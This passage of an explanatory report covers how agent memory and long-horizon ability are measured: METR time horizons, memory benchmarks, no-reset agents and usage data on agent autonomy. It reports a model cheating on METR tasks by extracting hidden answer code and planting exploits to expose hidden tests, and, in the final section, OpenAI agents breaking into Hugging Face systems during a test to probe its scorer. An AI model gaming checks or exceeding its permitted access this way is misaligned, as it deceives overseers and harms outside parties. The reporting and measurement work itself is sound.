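A product's behaviour doesn't show whether the developer trained the model for it. Codex would compact a session near the context limit whether or not OpenAI had trained the model to handle compaction, and the user would see much the same thing. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude keep notes in files, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic rewarded Claude for using the tool well.

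Developers have good reasons to leave such details out, since a method that works is useful to competitors and many documents have another purpose. A system card is mainly about safety, which explains why OpenAI described the training that protects users' edits. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says in general terms that reinforcement learning teaches its models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. That description could cover training on summaries without mentioning it.

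A developer might also train memory without thinking of it that way. If a company runs reinforcement learning in its ordinary harness, and that harness asks the model for a summary when the context fills up, the reward will affect those summaries along with everything else the model writes, unless the trainer excludes them from the loss. The same could happen with the closed agents that MiniMax connects to Forge, since a request for a summary may reach the model like any other request.

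For these reasons, a developer's silence about training memory is very weak evidence of whether it does so. An explicit statement is much better evidence that the training took place, but it reveals little about how well the training worked. To show that, the developer would have to publish a comparison like the one in *CompactionRL* for the model it deploys.

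## Tests of how long and how continuously agents can work

Developers' own scores are hard to compare, so outside testers have tried to put agents from different companies on one scale. The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have risen quickly, but it is hard to tell whether better memory or reinforcement learning is responsible.

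### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as it tests new models, describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. One success after an hour and another after four hours, for example, give a task length of two hours.
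3. It chooses a harness for the model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set.
4. Reviewers check any runs that look like cheating and rescore them if necessary.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and finds where it crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic. If $t$ is the human time, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

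$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The chance of success is one half when $t = h$. An 80% chance requires $(t/h)^{\beta} = 1/4$, so the 80% horizon is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. This is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta = 1$, and a smaller fraction when $\beta$ is lower and the curve is flatter.

A January 2026 post by one of the method's main authors lists common misreadings of the horizon, the first being that it measures how long an agent can work alone (METR, 2026). Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

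METR also requires a long task to be a single piece of work. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such tasks depend on earlier work, but if the whole attempt fits in the context window, the agent never has to decide what information to keep.

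### The series and its doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The table shows 50% horizons in minutes on the original suite and the new one, Time Horizon 1.1.

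| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, so the measured trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old values for the three earliest models.

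All of these figures predate a correction in March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which has little effect on a trend that spans around eight doublings. If only the newest values had fallen, an 89-day doubling time would have become roughly 93 days.

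After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). That was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of 16 hours according to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this reanalysis, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

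Some of the rapid growth since 2023 was across this flat stretch, because GPT-4 started at 3.5 minutes, but the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 was beyond it. Those two models were released nine months apart, which implies a doubling about every 113 days. That growth was still fast, though slower than the 89-day figure suggests.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

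METR warns that its Time Horizon 1.1 suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

METR's suite also has too few tasks that the best agents fail. To find where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, testers need both tasks it usually solves and tasks it usually fails. As Lee explains, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on its ability. The confidence interval for its 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

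Because there are so few long tasks, how a handful of runs are scored can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored these runs.

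| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Scoring cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Scoring it as success gives the model credit for something other than doing the task, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

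Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks can reward the same tricks, because an outcome reward is equally high for a real solution and for an exploit that the checker misses. METR's test can't show that Sol's cheating came from such training, though, and METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks also influence how often models cheat.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, presents newer measurements of abilities that matter for AI research. Its full title also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities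 continued to improve exponentially, but the models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What critics dispute

Some criticism concerns the human times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of testers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, estimated how much uncertainty in these times affects the horizons. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in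 either direction.

The doubling time is more reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. If all human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon changes by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. An untested bias could still affect it. If METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, the times for long tasks would be too short relative to the rest.

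METR acknowledges a bias in the other direction, because its human testers come to each task without background knowledge and probably take longer than a professional who already knows the project. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new hire than by someone who knows the project.

Another objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. Witkin cites differences from ordinary work that the original paper lists, including automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with and few penalties for mistakes. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI can do in OpenAI's own research grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. This evidence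 counts against using the trend to forecast real work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly.

Marcus mainly objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because an agent that fails half the time isn't reliable enough for much of the work people do. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the 80% horizon has followed a similar trend to the 50% horizon. The 80% figures also help test a simple theory of why agents fail on long tasks.

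### A constant rate of failure

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human time. This is the compounding of errors from the earlier discussion of theory, with minutes in place of steps. If the 50% horizon is $h$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The agent's success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. It falls to 50% at $h$, 25% at $2h$ and 12.5% at $3h$. Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

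$$t_{80} = h \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32\,h$$

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite, from which the constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two measured horizons imply a logistic curve with $\beta \approx 0.58$, which is much flatter than the constant-rate curve.

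| Human time | Predicted success, constant failure rate | Success on the fitted logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

The fitted curve predicts that the agent will fail more short tasks and complete more long ones than the constant-rate model does. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. An agent may fail a ten-minute task because it lacks a necessary skill, and may complete a ten-hour task because most of the work is easy for it.

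METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it were equally likely to fail on every task of a given length, it would succeed in all six runs on at most 7% of these tasks and fail in all six on at most 5%.

The curve could also flatten if the failure rate fell as each task went on, for instance because most failures came from misunderstanding the instructions at the start. But that alone wouldn't explain why repeated runs of the same task give the same result.

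The size of the gap is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The 27-minute figure also lies at the edge of the range where Fithian found that difficulty barely changes, so a small change in the success rate could move it a lot. The regularisation mistake may also have made the fitted curve too flat. Even if the 50% horizon were 20% lower, though, the prediction would still be 74 minutes.

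Estimates of the time horizon at very high reliability are even less certain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the fitted curve gives about seven seconds. Both numbers depend heavily on the assumed curve, and neither is a measurement.

If differences between tasks explain the gap, an agent with a longer horizon isn't necessarily better at sustained work. Its horizon could double because it learned to handle a kind of task it used to fail every time, even if it got no better at keeping track of its earlier work.

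### Following a given plan for many steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the 2025 paper cited earlier for its estimates of repeated mistakes, tests more directly how long a model can keep working accurately. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At each turn, it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. It needs no other knowledge and doesn't have to plan, so it only has to carry out simple steps without a mistake.

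Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, whereas the constant-rate model assumes it stays the same. To find out why, the researchers gave models artificial histories with different numbers of wrong answers. The more errors a model's history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Larger models had this problem too, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

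A failure rate that rises during a task would make the 80% horizon a *larger* fraction of the 50% horizon. If the rate rose in proportion to the time already spent, the fraction would be $\sqrt{0.32} \approx 0.57$, and the predicted 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 164 minutes. The measured 27 minutes is even further from that prediction. Agents on METR's tasks may still be affected by their own errors, because differences between tasks could hide the effect.

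GPT-5 completed over 1,000 steps in a single response, and Claude 4 Sonnet a little over 400. The models date from 2025, so these counts are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Mistakes also matter more in this task than in most agent work, because one wrong addition makes every later total wrong.

The experiment suggests that compaction could help even an agent that has learned nothing about managing memory. If past mistakes in the context encourage new ones, a harness that removes the old ones may raise the success rate. Researchers who see better results after compaction would then need to rule out this effect before crediting the quality of the summaries.

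### Tests of memory itself

Memory benchmarks measure more directly whether an agent retains the information it needs. They differ mainly in whether the agent has to act on what it remembers.

*LongMemEval* (2024) contains 500 questions about long conversation histories between a user and an assistant. Some ask for a single fact, and others require combining several sessions, working out when something happened, using the latest version of a fact that changed, or recognising that the history doesn't contain the answer. Commercial assistants and models with long context windows lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to find the relevant information in a long history.

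*MemoryAgentBench* (2025) gives an agent information in pieces, as if it were arriving over time, and tests whether the agent can retrieve details, learn a new task from examples, understand a long text as a whole, and replace outdated information. No memory system in the original tests did well on all four. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that the Memora benchmark deducts points when a system relies on memories that are no longer valid.

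In all of these tests, the agent mostly remembers material that someone else wrote. *MemoryArena* (2026) instead gives it a series of tasks, such as shopping, planning, searching for information and formal reasoning, in which later tasks depend on what the agent did or learned earlier. Agents that scored close to the maximum on LoCoMo, the conversation benchmark used to test Memory-R1 and Memory-R2, did poorly on MemoryArena. Agents evidently find it easier to recall a fact when asked about it than to recognise during other work that an old fact has become relevant.

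An agent can score poorly on connected tasks even when its memory works, because it may have the right information and still act badly. It can also score well because the harness's search function finds the right note automatically. To measure the model's contribution, testers would have to swap the model while keeping the harness fixed, and then replace the stored notes, as Luo and colleagues did with their coding agents.

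### Agents that work without a reset

Most benchmarks, including METR's, start every task in a clean environment. In real use, an agent may instead start with a long conversation, old files and the results of its own mistakes. In *No Reset* (2026, under review), Romain Froger and colleagues study agents that carry all of this from one task to the next.

The task sequences come from two existing benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro consists of software problems, while GAIA2 tests digital assistants in simulated applications that can change while the agent works. According to *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the GAIA2 tasks include searching emails, adding calendar events and waiting for notifications, and the agent has 101 tools.

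According to Voss, agents that scored well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable as history, files and errors accumulated. Froger and colleagues then trained agents on whole sequences of tasks, a method they call Seq-RL. The trained agents were more reliable in continuous work, and the improvement carried over to types of task they had not trained on.

Training on sequences of tasks can reward behaviour that ordinary training ignores. If an agent fixes a bug but leaves a broken configuration file behind, a reward that depends only on the bug is unaffected. If the next task starts in the same folder and its result also counts, the broken file can lower the agent's total reward. The trained agents may have learned to tidy up, to take better notes, or to ignore old material in their context. Voss's article gives no scores, so readers can't judge how large the improvement was or which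 of these changes mattered.

Keeping the old state can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares five agents on machine-learning research tasks, with and without the state they had built up on earlier ones. Its main measure is the difference in final score on hidden tests:

$$\text{gain} = 100 \times (R_{\text{persistent}} - R_{\text{reset}})$$

where a score of 0.62 with the old state and 0.57 without it, for example, would be a gain of 5 points. On average, all five agents reached good solutions sooner when they kept their state, and four of the five also started from a better first attempt. The effect on final scores varied greatly between agents and types of task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best without any old state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained substantially from keeping it, and nearly caught up with them.

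This finding is compatible with Voss's account because the quality of the accumulated state matters. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data-analysis tasks in which a user makes one request after another. Agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, apparently because they reused code and data they had already prepared. The researchers then reset the code environment once, partway through each task, and compared accuracy on the remaining requests with accuracy in runs without a reset. Resetting raised accuracy on tasks where the agent had been scoring under 30% and lowered it where the agent had been scoring over 70%.

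Some of that pattern may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers sorted tasks by accuracy on the same requests they used to measure the effect of the reset. Even without a reset, tasks on which the agent did unusually badly by chance would tend to go better the second time, and those on which it did unusually well would tend to go worse. Running the agent twice without a reset and sorting tasks by the first run alone would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

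Still, there is good reason to expect at least some of the effect, because old state contains useful work as well as mistakes. An agent that could tell them apart would do better than one that always kept or always discarded everything. Choosing what to keep is part of memory management, but in these experiments the researchers decided when to reset. The results therefore show that the choice matters, but not that agents have learned to make it.

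### Why a longer horizon doesn't show what improved

Different improvements to an agent can lengthen its time horizon by the same amount. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate, and 60% of its failures come from writing bad code and 40% from losing track of earlier information. Eliminating every memory failure would cut the failure rate by 40% and lengthen the horizon by about 67%. Eliminating two-thirds of the coding failures, with no change in memory, would have the same effect, so the two agents would appear at the same point on METR's chart.

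METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the rise in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. It doesn't list memory management, which may still have contributed to reliability. The explanation dates from early 2025, when the best models had time horizons of less than two hours. Forgetting earlier work could be a larger problem on tasks that take people several days.

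Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from harnesses, code interpreters and programs that check the model's work. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation for the earlier part of the series, because METR ran most of the models in the same harness, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. When METR later switched to different testing software, its estimate on the original tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 94 to 78 minutes for o3. These changes are small compared with the roughly 90-fold increase from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

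Marcus could be right about newer models, since METR now chooses among several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. If a new model gets a harness that suits it better, the measured gain includes the effects of both the model and the harness.

Even when the harness stays the same, a new model may differ from the old one in size, training text, imitation data and reinforcement learning. The best evidence for the role of reinforcement learning is how progress varies across kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these fields, which suits them to reinforcement learning. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. The weaker results on judgement tasks in METR's November update also fit this pattern.

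Other explanations are possible. Developers tried to improve coding and mathematics, so they probably also collected more text and demonstrations in those fields. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the pace of progress hard to detect. Judgement tasks may also be more difficult, whatever the training method.

A developer could test whether reinforcement learning lengthens the horizon by comparing models from just before and just after that stage of training, in the same harness and on tasks with known human completion times. Running the comparison with a context window too small for the longer tasks, and again with one large enough for all of them, would show how much of the gain depends on memory. A larger gain in the small window, as in the *CompactionRL* experiments, would suggest that the agent had also learned to choose what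 to keep.

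## Records of agents in use

Most benchmark testers leave an agent alone until it finishes a task. In ordinary use, people approve its actions, interrupt it and answer its questions, so records of use show how much independence people give agents. These records are weaker evidence of what agents could do alone. They also rarely show why results improved, because users, tasks and models all change at once.

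### How Anthropic measured autonomy

Anthropic's study of February 2026 combined two kinds of records. Claude Code provided complete sessions, so Anthropic could time every turn and count approvals and interruptions, but people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents. It analysed each call separately because it couldn't reliably link a customer's requests into sessions. In this sample, an agent that edits 100 files counts 100 times as much as one that sends a single email. This may partly explain why software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

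Anthropic timed the turns directly and used Claude to estimate the task's complexity, its risk and whether a person was involved, based on each tool call and its context. Anthropic's staff checked some of these classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper bounds.

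### The longest turns

Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat from mid-January. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable, so the growth was confined to a tiny share of turns. A later Anthropic study found about four turns in a typical session. If the longest 0.1% of turns were spread evenly across sessions, about one session in 250 would contain one, though they probably cluster among a few heavy users.

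The figure could have fallen in January without anyone giving Claude less freedom. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the newcomers made as many turns as the existing users but no long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns, and the cutoff would drop even if nobody changed how they worked. Anthropic also suspects that people moved from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the figure rebounded when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

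Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* contains later figures, from the Claude Code telemetry of companies that track their engineering work with Jellyfish's software. In data up to late April 2026, the 99th percentile of turn length was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. The median was one minute, the shortest length that Jellyfish's formula allows, so it is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds. The two studies cover different users and measure turns differently, so the 94 minutes don't show that the longest turns doubled again after January.

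### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code prompts the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

These two trends are compatible because users who stop approving every command can no longer reject a bad one before it runs, so they have to interrupt the agent to correct its course. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

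Growing trust probably doesn't fully explain automatic approval. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published the study. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been willing to grant more autonomy from the start.

In the API sample, Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as having a person involved, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every action becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Of all calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000 in the sample, looked irreversible.

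Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A new model that asked more questions could have shorter turns than its predecessor even if it were better at working alone.

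Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. The agent may have lost some of this information when its history was compacted, and users may never have provided some of it. The category combines both cases, so it can't show how often poor memory leads people to intervene.

### Can models handle more autonomy than they get?

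Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its evidence is the steady increase in the length of the longest turns, its own employees' use of Claude Code, and METR's time horizons.

Claude's longest turns lengthened smoothly rather than suddenly with each new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users were learning to trust abilities the models already had. But a sudden gain in ability could also produce a smooth curve, because people switch to a new model at different times and need time to find out what it can do. Jellyfish separated the data by model and found a more abrupt change. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes, while for Opus 4.7 it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption before settling near 90. Since the spike didn't last, it may reflect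 who tried the model first more than the model itself.

Among Anthropic's employees, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both difficulty and success. Anthropic also released new models in those months, so these figures don't establish an overhang, which would mean that the same model could have done as well with less help.

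The comparison with METR's time horizon is the weakest support for a gap between the autonomy agents can handle and the autonomy users give them, because human working time and an agent's elapsed time aren't directly comparable. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. The longest turns in Claude Code last roughly that long, so there might be no gap in those turns. Typical turns are much shorter, but a short turn doesn't show that the user is withholding autonomy, since some tasks, such as renaming a variable, take Claude less than a minute.

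Turn length can also exaggerate how much an agent does. In a small sample of very long runs that Jellyfish examined, one agent had spent more than three hours waiting for automated builds and tests to finish. Another checked something every ten minutes and never produced any output. Such runs count as highly autonomous when autonomy is measured by duration, but they need few decisions and little memory.

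Jellyfish describes the longest turns as more productive because they averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of code changes), against 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile. This advantage probably disappears when output is measured per hour. The longest turns lasted at least 94 minutes, so they yielded at most 0.26 commits per hour, whereas short turns would yield 0.6 per hour if they averaged two minutes. Jellyfish also found that 83% of the longest turns had little human involvement, but this is partly because it measures involvement as a share of the turn's time. A minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one.

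An overhang is still plausible, since many users leave the default approval setting on even for harmless commands. A developer could measure it by randomly assigning users of one model to different approval settings and comparing both the results and the damage, but neither Anthropic nor Jellyfish did this.

### Who decides what to do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

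Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, with about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions and 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. An agent can therefore take many actions in a row while the user keeps close control over the goal. Many of these users are still closer to collaborators than to observers in the levels of autonomy proposed by Feng, McDonald and Zhang.

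Autonomy also varied with the user's expertise in the task. In a typical session, a prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and a prompt from an expert led to 12. Much of this difference reflects who the users were and what they asked for. After controlling for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up its five-point scale of expertise. That compounds to about 41% from novice to expert, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

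Success rose with expertise as well. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble without any code written, compared with 5–7% for the other groups. This complicates the idea of an overhang, because the autonomy a model can handle depends partly on who is directing it. A novice who approved everything automatically might not get an expert's results.

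The ratings may be partly circular because different classifiers judged the user's expertise and the session's success from the same conversation. The evidence for expertise included whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user whose session went smoothly may have looked more expert. Anthropic compared some classifications with automatic logs and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes.

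The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and nobody converses with it. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. Agents are also likely to be most independent in this kind of use, so the averages for interactive sessions probably understate the autonomy of Claude Code as a whole.

### Agents that help to build AI

AI developers have also begun to publish how much their own researchers rely on agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often researchers stepped in during agents' tasks. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside view. The figures come from quite different raters.

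| Finding | Records used | Who or what made the rating |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of successful 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI involved human intervention | Researchers' sessions with coding agents | An AI classifier |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Slack messages and other internal documents | Anthropic's own models |
| Anthropic's staff are about 12 times as productive with its best internal model | Informal polls and interviews | The staff themselves |
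| Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks | METR, using data from Anthropic |

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. This ratio measures running time and doesn't show how much research the agents did compared with the people.

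The 4–8 hours in OpenAI's figure are an estimate of how long a person would need. The classifier estimated success only where it found a clear outcome, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. The finding also covers only successful tasks. For example, if 60% of these tasks succeeded and 55% of the successes involved help, agents would have completed 27% of the tasks unaided. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July but that agents still need significant steering, especially on more complex tasks.

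In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used OpenAI's chart to estimate how long a task can be before agents' rate of success without intervention falls below 80%. His estimate was roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026, and similar for July alone. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. Naam contrasts the 15-minute estimate with an 80% horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which he extrapolated from other benchmark scores.

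Naam acknowledges that the comparison is not direct. METR's testers don't step in, so the agent succeeds or fails alone. A researcher at OpenAI may intervene to add an idea, change the goal or save time, even if the agent would have succeeded. If researchers did that in one run out of five, even a perfect agent could not succeed without intervention more than 80% of the time. Naam's 15 minutes is therefore a better measure of how agents and researchers currently work together than of the limit of what the agents can do.

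Anthropic's 26% is the share of work rated AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. Mint reports that the AL4 share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and that none was at AL5.

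Even when Claude "leads" the work, a person may still choose the task, supervise and step in, so the 26% is compatible with frequent interventions like those at OpenAI. The share can also rise without Claude taking over work from people. If the index counts all the work done, and agents add 35 units of Claude-led work to 100 units that people carry on as before, Claude leads 26% of the new total. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings, which is another reason to treat the 26% with caution. The trend is somewhat more informative, if the rating method and the records stayed the same.

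METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

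The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remained in control and that most of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. A better assistant can speed up research a great deal without being given more autonomy.

METR treated the staff's estimate of a 12-fold gain as very weak evidence. The polls took little effort to answer, and a speed-up in one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of an Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that earlier research had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

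Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision but accepted that it made METR's work harder to verify. Because of the redactions, readers can't tell whether changes in reinforcement learning contributed to the acceleration.

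### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers. The agents persisted with a goal related to their score and went well beyond the systems and actions they had permission to use.

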